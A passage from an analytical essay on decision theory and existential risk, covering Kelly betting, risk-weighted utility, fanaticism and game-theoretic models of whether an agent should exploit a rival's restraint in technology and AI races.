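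The economist Paul Samuelson rejected this kind of argument in 1971. He accepted that a gambler who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up ahead of one who follows a different fixed rule, given enough rounds, but he denied that everyone must therefore prefer Kelly's rule. With the 51% coin, a gambler who bets everything each time has higher expected wealth than the Kelly gambler after any number of rounds. A more cautious person, with a risk aversion of 2, would bet 1% each time and accept slower growth in return for smaller losses. Neither has made a logical mistake, so a rational agent may or may not prefer to maximise growth.

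A later paper on the growth approach, *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), shows that when gains and losses compound, an agent that maximises growth behaves exactly like one that maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent with some other utility function is irrational. Samuelson's position is stronger, because what will almost certainly happen in the long run doesn't settle how much the unlikely outcomes should matter.

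Kelly's rule has two practical problems for A. First, it tells a bettor what fraction of its wealth to stake, and although A can stake 2% of its budget on a project, it cannot stake 2% of civilisation. Second, the rule cannot rank A's courses of action if A faces any risk of collapse that it cannot avoid. Even a 0.1% yearly chance makes the expected logarithm of A's wealth minus infinity on both the safe course and the reckless one. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods are not meant for a bet after which the player drops dead.

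### Counting the stake in bits

An agent that measures its freedom in bits also uses a logarithm, but it scores death as zero, so death is only a finite loss. Suppose the agent holds *b* bits and will live equally long if it refuses the gamble or wins it. Doubling its options adds one bit, and collapse removes all of them, so it refuses the 51% gamble when

0.51 × (*b* + 1) < *b*, that is, when *b* > 0.51/0.49 ≈ 1.04

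An agent with two options has 1 bit of freedom and would take the gamble, but an agent with three options has about 1.58 bits and would refuse. An agent with eight options, or 3 bits, would need at least a 75% chance of success to accept, and one with a thousand options would need about 91%. The required chance rises because an agent with more freedom loses more by failing, while a successful doubling always adds one bit.

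A large enough prize still changes its mind. At 51%, an agent with eight options would accept a gamble that offered at least 59.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

A logarithm makes an agent cautious by reducing the value of extra options. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which an agent can value every extra unit equally and still be cautious, because it gives more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble with two outcomes, its risk-weighted value is

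worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, with *k* greater than 1. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the worst and adds each further improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well.

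*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates this with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable, and Buchak's theory allows it for any *k* above about 1.03.

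He then applies the theory to the survival of humanity. In his model, humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct within a century, a one in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years, and a one in ten million chance of a billion miserable ones. Otherwise the future is mediocre. The happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and the miserable one −10¹⁹, where a unit is one very happy year of one person's life. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, someone who maximises expected value should try to prevent extinction.

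With *k* = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to 1.5 in ten million. The miserable future then counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Extinction rules out both, so a moderately cautious agent who cares about total happiness should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end for humanity to one that works to prolong human survival. Pettigrew does not say whether we should accept this conclusion or reject one of the premises. Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the preference for extinction begins at a *k* of about 1.38.

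The argument works only if some future is worse than extinction. For an agent that wants only options, no future is worse, because extinction leaves it with none and even the worst life A could lead scores at least as high. However cautious A is, it therefore never has a reason to bring about its own end, and caution makes it less willing to risk its survival. With *k* = 1.5, the chance of success A needs before risking eight options for sixteen rises from 75% to 83%. In the earlier choice between a safe life with 2 bits a year and a risky life with 3, this caution has the same effect as raising the yearly hazard by half. A then takes the risk only for horizons up to 59 years, instead of 88.

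The result would change if A cared about more than options. A government that cared about its people's suffering might consider some futures worse than collapse, and Pettigrew's argument would then apply to it.

Mogensen replies to Pettigrew by supposing that we are unsure how much happiness and suffering there is elsewhere in the universe. That uncertainty remains whether or not humanity survives, so extinction no longer looks like a way to avoid risk. In his illustration, there is a 60% chance that the rest of the universe contributes nothing, a 20% chance of an enormous surplus of happiness, and a 20% chance of an enormous surplus of suffering. Survival then ranks above extinction even when *k* is as high as 21. Such background uncertainty tends to make cautious agents choose as if they were maximising expected value. But it would not make A less cautious about its own survival, since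 A has no options elsewhere that would outlast a collapse.

Much of the danger would fall on people who have no say in A's decision. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak goes further, saying that someone choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She puts that limit near the point where the worse half of outcomes counts five times as much as the better half. At that level, A would need an 89% chance of success before risking eight options for sixteen. Mogensen argues that Buchak's principle rests on respect for other people and has little to do with making outcomes better. The principle would therefore limit what A may do to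 others, without showing that a gamble fails to serve A's own aim.

### Tiny chances of vast futures

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

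*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* proves that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless agent will give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something vast. A timid agent will sometimes turn down a larger prize, however much larger, to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. A non-transitive agent can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, or something close to it, which he calls fanaticism.

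*Introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes the case closest to A's situation, a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it but has a one in a billion chance of giving them a happy life of a trillion years. The expected lifespan is a thousand years, so someone who maximises expected years of life should drink it.

Measuring options in bits only partly protects A from gambles with a tiny chance of success. The logarithm reduces the value of extra options within a year, but the value of extra years still adds up without limit. Suppose A has 3 bits a year and a 1% yearly hazard, so it can expect 300 bits over its lifetime. A technology has a one in a billion chance of success and otherwise causes immediate collapse. If success left A's lifespan unchanged, the technology would have to give A more than 3 billion bits a year to be worth trying. The number of options would then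 have about 900 million digits, which no one could plausibly promise. But if success let A live for a trillion years at its present 3 bits a year, the gamble would be worth 3,000 bits, ten times what A can expect now.

Buchak's theory doesn't remove the problem either. With *k* = 1.5, A would refuse the trillion-year gamble but would accept if the prize were a little over two quadrillion years. Wilkinson notes that Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if the agent's risk function gives some small probabilities no weight.

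### A ceiling on value

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, and timid exactly when it has one. The random-goal measure has an upper limit of 1, with eight options valued at 0.89 and death at 0.50. A would therefore need at least a 78% chance of success to risk collapse, even if success brought an unlimited number of options.

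| How A values eight options | Chance of success needed to double them | Chance needed for an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | 50% | Any chance above zero |
| By logarithm | 75% | Any chance above zero |
| By logarithm, with Buchak's weighting at *k* = 1.5 | 83% | Any chance above zero |
| Best of several random goals | 88% | 78% |

The table assumes that A lives equally long whether it refuses the gamble or wins it. To resist the promise of a very long life, A also needs a limit on the value of extra years. With a pure time preference of 1%, an endless life at 3 bits a year is worth 300 bits. A's present prospects, at a 1% hazard, are worth 150 bits, so it would refuse any gamble with less than a 50% chance of success. But this protection requires A to care less about the distant future, which fits badly with its aim.

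Orthodox decision theory gives some support to a limit on utility. Mogensen explains that if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, the usual axioms of rational choice, suitably extended, require bounded utility. Without a limit, an agent may rank a gamble above every prize it could win. In the St Petersburg game, the standard example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, although every possible prize is finite.

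Peters and Gell-Mann think no such limit is needed. Karl Menger argued in 1934 that a logarithmic gambler would pay any price for a version of the game whose prizes grow fast enough. Peters and Gell-Mann answer that the gambler would never pay so much that the smallest prize left them bankrupt. They are right, but the gambler would still hand over almost everything, and an agent that treats ruin as a finite loss cannot use this reply. They also observe that physical quantities are finite, which limits how useful anything can be. For A this limit may be too high to help. Mogensen mentions that the brightening sun will boil away the seas in one to two billion years. If A could last one billion years at 3 bits a year, its best possible future would be worth 3 billion bits, and it would still accept the gamble at any odds better than one in ten million.

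A lower ceiling makes A timid. An agent with a thousand options would score 0.999 on the random-goal measure, so no prize would persuade it to accept a one-off risk of 0.2%. This timidity is hardly a flaw in an agent that wants to keep its options, since they already serve almost any goal it might have. It is harder to defend when the prize is extra years of life, because the thousandth year seems as good as the first.

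Wilkinson raises a further objection, which he calls the Egyptology Objection. If the total value of history has a ceiling, the best choice today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, though nothing we do can change that. He has since defended the argument against its critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. A faces a version of this problem. Suppose that A values a lifetime total of *x* bits at *x*/(*x* + 300), which can never exceed 1, and must choose between 100 more bits for certain and an even chance of 210 or none. It takes the certain 100 if it has no bits yet, but gambles if it has already enjoyed 3,000. New information about A's past could therefore change its policy. A could avoid this by counting only the bits still to come, but the scale would then restart every year, and A might abandon plans it had made earlier.

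### Ignoring small chances

Another escape is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this on the ground that we live only once. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many similar choices, but a single life doesn't contain enough choices for a one in a billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people around the world make moral decisions, so even very unlikely gambles succeed for somebody. He concedes that Monton's argument looks reasonable when an agent is choosing for the sake of its own life. The argument is stronger still for A, because A cannot repeat a gamble that has destroyed it.

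A would have to apply the threshold to its plan as a whole, because ignoring small chances one decision at a time can hide a large danger. The risky course in the earlier example carried a hazard of 0.6% a year, or about one in 60,000 a day. If A reviewed its programme every morning and ignored any chance below one in 10,000, it would never count this danger, and would have a 55% chance of surviving the century on that course. Applied to the whole plan, the threshold limits how far ahead A looks. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about one in 22,000, so ignoring chances below that means ignoring everything later.

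The position of the threshold is arbitrary but greatly affects A's choices. A would prefer one extra option at odds just above the threshold to any number of options at odds just below it. Wilkinson finds this sensitivity absurd, and adds that people rarely know probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule. The objection is weaker for gambles on survival, because A can set the threshold far above one in a billion and refuse all gambles at roughly those odds without knowing the exact figures. A will have difficulty only with gambles whose odds are close to the threshold.

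### Accepting the gamble, or refusing to rank it

Wilkinson gives little weight to how odd fanaticism seems, because our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites research in which jurors were equally willing to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in a hundred or one in a million. He argues for fanaticism by pointing to problems with the alternatives. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must at some point refuse a trade like the devil's.

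Some views also let A decline the choice. Another forum digest called *Summary*, of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes a view on which an agent's preferences may be incomplete, so it need not be either fanatical or opposed to fanaticism. A could then refuse to gamble its survival without being irrational, but it could not criticise a rival that took the gamble. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), responds to Beckstead and Thomas by suggesting that we can stop using formal decision theory when it leads to bad results. This lets A refuse the potion, but A must still judge when the stakes have become too large for the method.

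Even if A accepts fanaticism, it need not gamble, because survival also gives it a chance of a vast future, and a reckless programme puts that chance at risk. If patience gives A even a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-year future, A should refuse a gamble that offers a one-in-a-billion chance of the same one. But that defence works only when patience and the gamble could lead to the same future. If someone promises A a future so large that patience could never reach it, and A places no upper limit on value, A can refuse only by showing that the promise is impossible or that its probability falls as fast as the promised value rises.

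## When it pays to exploit a restrained rival

The gambles so far had a fixed chance of success, whatever anyone else did. B's restraint makes it easier for A to win a lead, but it also lowers the background hazard, which gives A more to lose from a risky act.

### What counts as exploitation

A exploits B only if A gains an advantage that depends on B's restraint and adds to the danger both face. If A wins B's customers by inventing a cheaper battery, nobody is in more danger, so this is ordinary competition. If A leaves its programme as it is and benefits from the extra safety that B's restraint provides, it is free riding. If A speeds up because it expects B to break its own limits soon, it is acting pre-emptively.

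Governments have an obvious motive to describe exploitation as pre-emption. But if A would speed up even if it were certain that B would stay slow for good, it isn't acting out of fear of B, so the move isn't pre-emption.

Economists have studied a similar temptation in pollution, where one country's restraint benefits everyone. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) considers a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Other countries then suffer less from pollution, so an extra tonne does them less harm, and they may emit more. If they do, total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut, or even rise. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its own government to act alone.

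Suppose the harm A suffers from an extra tonne rises by a fixed amount with each tonne of total emissions, and the benefit A gets from an extra tonne falls by the same amount with each tonne A itself emits. If B cuts ten tonnes, A will emit five more.

Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free riding, carbon leakage and an income effect. Leakage is the closest of these to exploitation. Production moves from the country that has cut its emissions to one that hasn't, and the second country gains business it could not otherwise have won and pollutes more as a result.

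One side's restraint can also lead the other to hold back. Brandt (2013) argues that if a country's pollution cut credibly signals that pollution does great damage, other countries will cut theirs too, and the total will fall. B may have slowed down because it knows something about the danger that A doesn't. In that case, A should raise its estimate of how dangerous its own programme is.

When a neighbour takes fewer risks, there is a longer future to lose, so the next risk of collapse does more harm. With pollution, a neighbour's restraint makes the next tonne less harmful, so Hoel's reasoning doesn't carry over directly to survival.

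### A game with two speeds

In an invented game, A and B each choose permanently between a slow programme and a fast one. If both choose the same programme, each gets a payoff of 1 a year. If only one chooses the fast programme, it gets 1.5 a year and the other gets 0.5. A collapse would end the payoffs to both. A steady payoff is again worth the yearly amount divided by the sum of pure time preference and the hazard rate.

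| | Both slow | Only A fast | Only A slow | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's yearly payoff | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared hazard per year | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Value to A, no time preference | 1,000 | 250 | 83 | 91 |
| Value to A, 2% time preference | 47.6 | 57.7 | 19.2 | 32.3 |
| Value to A, no time preference but a 2% background hazard | 50 | 60 | 20 | 33 |

With no time preference, A does best by copying B. If B is slow, A gets 1,000 by being slow and 250 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets slightly more by being fast too. This is an assurance game with two Nash equilibria, one where both players are slow and one where both are fast. Both prefer to be slow if they can trust each other to do the same.

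At 2% time preference, A and B each do better by being fast, whatever the other does, so they end up with 32.3 each when they could have had 47.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A perfectly patient agent faces the same dilemma if the background hazard is 2% instead of 0.1%, because it expects a short future whatever it does.

A patient A has much more to lose by speeding up when B is restrained. When B is slow, a single fast year gains A 0.5 at an expected loss of 5, as in the earlier example of one risky year. When B is fast, a fast year still gains A 0.5, but the expected loss is about 0.4 because A's future is worth only 83 if it stays slow.

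A general test follows from these values. Let *g* be the proportional increase in A's yearly payoff from exploiting B, *d* the hazard this adds, *r* pure time preference, and *b* the background hazard, including B's contribution. If B never reacts, exploitation pays when

(1 + *g*)/(*r* + *b* + *d*) > 1/(*r* + *b*)

which simplifies to

*g* > *d*/(*r* + *b*)

A should exploit B only if the proportional gain, *g*, exceeds the added hazard, *d*, divided by the sum of A's time preference, *r*, and the background hazard, *b*. In the game, *g* is 50% and *d* is 0.5 percentage points, so *r* + *b* must be above 1%. With a background hazard of 0.1%, A's time preference would have to be above 0.9%.

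In the test, B's restraint lowers *b*, which makes exploitation less attractive, but it may also lower *d* if A can now win the same lead with less haste. For exploitation to pay, a patient A would have to win its 50% lead while adding less than 0.05 percentage points of hazard, a tenth of the amount assumed in the game.

The gain also depends on how A measures freedom of action. If A measures it in bits, starts with 10, and its options grow in proportion to its resources, a 50% increase in resources adds log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. Then *g* is under 6%, and A should exploit B only if *r* + *b* is above about 8.5%. If A counted its options one by one instead, the threshold would be 1%.

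A short horizon has much the same effect as impatience. Even with no time preference, A will exploit B if it ignores everything beyond roughly the next 180 years. Few governments look that far ahead, and their leaders' personal horizons are even shorter. A forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, describes a 55-year-old who can either have a powerful AI today at a 50% risk of extinction or leave the world to wait seventy years for one with a 1% risk. If the AI could cure ageing, taking the higher risk might be in that person's selfish interest. Leaders may therefore gain personally from exploiting B even when their state would do best to leave B alone.

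Even a patient A has to judge how likely B is to stay slow. With no time preference, A should be slow if it thinks B is at least 1% likely to be slow too, because mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome. The required probability rises to 36% at a time preference of 0.5%, and to 81% at 0.8%. Above 0.9%, A would exploit B even if it were certain that B would stay slow.

### When the danger ends but the lead lasts

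In the game, A's speed stays dangerous for ever. If the danger is instead a transition risk, it may pass once the technology works. Suppose that speed adds its 0.5 percentage points of hazard for only *T* years, after which the hazard returns to 0.1%, and that A keeps its payoff of 1.5 for as long as civilisation lasts. For an A with no time preference, exploiting B is then worth

1.5 × [(1 − e^(−0.006*T*))/0.006 + e^(−0.006*T*)/0.001]

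compared with 1,000 for staying slow. Exploitation pays if the dangerous phase is shorter than about 85 years.

Patience no longer protects B, because A's gain now lasts as long as its loss would. A has only a 60% chance of surviving an 85-year phase, compared with 92% if both had stayed slow, but A would accept those odds for a payoff 50% larger.

An agent that values extra options less will accept only a much shorter dangerous phase. If A starts with 10 bits of options and the lead adds 0.585 bits, the longest phase it will accept falls from 85 years to about 11. If A starts with eight options, or 3 bits, the limit is about 36 years. An agent that starts with eight options and averages over random goals would accept about 17 years. If A already has many options, it should therefore leave B alone unless the danger will end soon.

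A's lead also has to last. Suppose the dangerous phase takes twenty years and A's payoff eventually falls back to 1 as B catches up. With the original payoffs, A would have to stay ahead for about 210 years after the danger ended to break even. If B abandons its restraint as soon as A pulls ahead, A takes on the extra danger without getting the lead.

### Races for a single prize

Models with yearly payoffs suit rivals who can coexist. In a race that only one side can win, a team that is too careful may lose everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

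The winning team's AI works with probability *s*, the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a level of safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

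*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* > Δ/*e*

To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, its safety can be no higher than 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. If the leader is any more careful, the runner-up can exploit its restraint.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2:

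| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, since losing matters less. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

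Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows every capability, because a team cuts its safety when it can see that a rival is close. When skill matters little and enmity is low, though, shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The danger of sharing information is a problem for inspections, because an inspector who confirms that B is slow may also find out how small a sprint A would need to overtake it.

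The model has no future beyond the race, and disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) drops the second assumption. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A safe win is worth 1. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. If that happens, both states suffer a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1.

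In one possible outcome, which they call "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. Suppose the winner takes everything, the gap between the states is 0.2, and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, the trailing state has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the leading state pauses, its chance rises to 38%. Their formulas imply that the trailing state should race in that case if *C* is below about 3.6, and that the leading state should pause even if its rival races, provided *C* is above about 1.4.

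The temptation to exploit a rival's pause depends on who is ahead. At the same gap, the leading state never gains by racing against a rival that pauses, because it will probably win anyway. If the two are level, each gains by exploiting the other's pause only when *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, level states are in an assurance game. So a state should worry more about exploitation by a weaker rival than by an equal, provided they agree about how bad a disaster would be, as the model assumes. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once.

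Growing wealth might also weaken the temptation. The draft thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines Jones's growth model with the race model from Armstrong and colleagues. In this model, once the AI has made both teams rich, the runner-up gains less by winning and stops trying to overtake. But the draft's condition for this omits the extra consumption the runner-up would gain by running the AI for longer.

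The omission changes the result in one of the draft's examples, where growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, the loser forfeits 30% of the winner's consumption, and the leader's advantage is worth 1.8 years of AI use. In the draft, the leader runs the AI for about 140 years, with a 25% chance of survival (misprinted as 0.25%). With the missing consumption included, the leader runs it for about 239 years, and the chance of survival falls to 9%. A single planner would stop after 40 years, with a 67% chance of survival.

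### The case for racing to a decisive lead

A defender of racing can object that these examples treat a lead as a modest advantage, when the technology might settle the contest for good. Bostrom's term for this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the argument for seeking one looks straightforward but contains several premises that need separate examination. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

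1. Superintelligence could give a state a decisive advantage.
2. The first state to build it would stay ahead for long enough to use that advantage.
3. If A holds back, a rival will build it.
4. Being at that rival's mercy would be about as bad for A as extinction.
5. A has a good enough chance of building it without losing control or starting a war.

Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay from 2024. He also co-wrote the work on growth and existential risk with Trammell.

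No one knows whether superintelligence would give a state such power. To do so, superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability and defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say in *The Manhattan Trap*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

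There is more evidence about how long a lead might last, though it comes from weaker technologies. Kokotajlo (2019) notes that several nations were always at the leading edge of the Industrial Revolution and kept each other in check, although he still considers a decisive advantage plausible. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. If B can copy A's work within a few years, A gains very little by accepting the danger.

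B's restraint most directly contradicts the premise that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. Aschenbrenner expects no such restraint, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, but warn that talk of a race could push China into one. If B has slowed down and will stay slow, A cannot justify speeding up by saying that B would otherwise get there first.

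In a numerical example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China's restraint lowered the 20% to 5%, the same state should hold back.

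The comparison also assumes that domination is as bad as extinction. If domination were only half as bad, and were the only thing that could go wrong when China built it, the two choices would be equally bad. Cold War strategists expressed the harsher view in the slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

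Aschenbrenner's best argument about control is that a "healthy lead" would let the leader slow down when it mattered and spend the extra time on safety. A patient agent should take this seriously. Suppose A sprints for ten years at the game's 0.6% hazard and gains no extra payoff. The sprint is still worthwhile if A's lead then lets it permanently reduce the hazard from 0.1% to just 0.095%.

Such a small gain in safety would justify the sprint only because it lasts forever, so A would need good evidence that its lead could deliver a lasting gain. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumes the leader would want to use its lead to improve safety. He also assumes that China would not go to war first, and would then accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. A restrained B might agree to reduce the hazard jointly, which would spare A the ten dangerous years.

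Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a decisive advantage, and their main objection to racing follows from it. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, an informed rival has reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. A could avoid this only if its rival didn't understand the technology, didn't know about A's programme, or expected to win. But a rival that doesn't understand the technology isn't racing for it, a programme of that size would be hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win is close enough to leave A no time for safety. If the rival can steal A's work by spying, A gains no lasting lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

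A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. They would be more likely to lose control because the system would have to improve very quickly to pull so far ahead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so A might win the race and still lose its options to a small group within it.

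Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore support an agreement.

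They chose those payoffs to represent states that care above all about survival. In the game with two speeds, if A is less patient, with a time preference above 0.9%, it would exploit a rival whose restraint it could verify perfectly, so inspections alone would not help. Models from RAND, an American research institute, also cover both possibilities. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines the two games in one model that depends on what states believe about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation may become possible once a race model includes existential risks that build up over time.

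A third RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is closer to A's own aim. It proposes that the United States try to avoid strategic disaster and keep its decision-makers' long-term options as wide as possible, whether or not it wins the race. A could use the respite that B's restraint gives it to do the same. In the two-speed game, if B stays slow, a patient A should be willing to give up as much as a tenth of its yearly payoff forever to lower the shared hazard from 0.1% to 0.09%.

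## Repeated play, commitments and correlated choice as reasons not to exploit

In the prisoner's-dilemma version of the two-speed game, with a time preference of 2%, A gets 57.7 by exploiting B, 47.6 if both stay slow, 32.3 if both speed up and 19.2 if only B speeds up. But in that game each side chooses once, permanently and independently of the other. In practice B may retaliate, restrain itself only as long as A does, or tend to choose as A chooses because the two think alike. Any of these might give even an impatient A a reason to hold back.

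### The threat of retaliation

Suppose A speeds up in secret. After *T* years B finds out and speeds up too, and A's lead disappears at once. Exploitation is then worth

57.7 − (57.7 − 32.3) × e^(−0.026*T*)

where 0.026 is A's time preference plus the 0.6% hazard while only A is fast. This beats the 47.6 from mutual restraint only if A stays hidden for about 36 years. If A can't tell when B will find out, it should stay slow as long as the chance of discovery is above about 1.7% a year.

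B's retaliation hurts A only by ending A's lead and raising the hazard that both face. B would still retaliate, because it gets 32.3 by speeding up and 19.2 by staying slow. If B preferred to stay slow, A could ignore the threat of retaliation.

The general result behind this is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) considers players who repeat the same game indefinitely. If they discount the future little enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. For A this minimum is 32.3, its best result against a fast B. With two players, the theorem holds even if players can only make threats they would want to carry out.

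The simplest strategy, due to James Friedman, is to cooperate until someone cheats and then play the equilibrium of the one-off game forever. Suppose each side earns 3 a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and a lone cheat earns 5. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat works only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. Players patient enough to give the next round 60% of the weight of this one would meet that condition, but if they have only an 80% chance of surviving to play it, its weight falls to 48% and the threat no longer deters cheating.

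A higher hazard weakens B's threat in the same way. If the background hazard were two percentage points higher, A would need to stay hidden for about 10 years instead of 36, and inspectors would need an 8% chance a year of catching it. Strictly, the theorem assumes that the players' conduct doesn't affect whether there is another round, which is untrue of A and B.

The folk theorem also allows stable outcomes other than full restraint, including some that are much worse for B. Suppose B always stays slow and A speeds up a fifth of the time. On average A earns 1.1 a year and B 0.9, with a hazard of 0.2%, so A's future is worth 50 and B's about 41. B still does better than the 32.3 it would get if restraint broke down altogether, so it may put up with some exploitation.

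Retaliation can be temporary. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, punishment lasts for a set number of rounds and then cooperation resumes. If A exploited its rival undetected for five years, about three years of racing by both sides would cancel A's gain. A race of that length would be much safer than a permanent one, but it would still carry about a 3% risk of collapse.

B also has to know whom to punish. In practice it would see A's speed only through signs such as accidents or purchases of equipment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove a version of the theorem for such cases. Its central condition is that cheating by one player must not produce the same pattern of public signs as cheating by another. Accidents alone don't meet this condition, because a fast A and a fast B add the same half a percentage point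 to the hazard. If accidents became more common, B would know that it hadn't sped up, but A could accuse B, and an outside inspector couldn't tell from the accidents which of them had.

The threat is weakest when A's lead is hard to undo. If B needs ten years to catch up after discovering the exploitation, A has to keep it hidden for about 29 years instead of 36. If B can never catch up, A earns 1.5 a year and B 0.5 whatever B does. Exploitation is then worth 48.4 to A, slightly more than mutual restraint, even if B finds out on the first day and speeds up. B would have no reason to speed up, since doing so would lower the value of its own future from 19.2 to 16.1, so A can expect the full 57.7.

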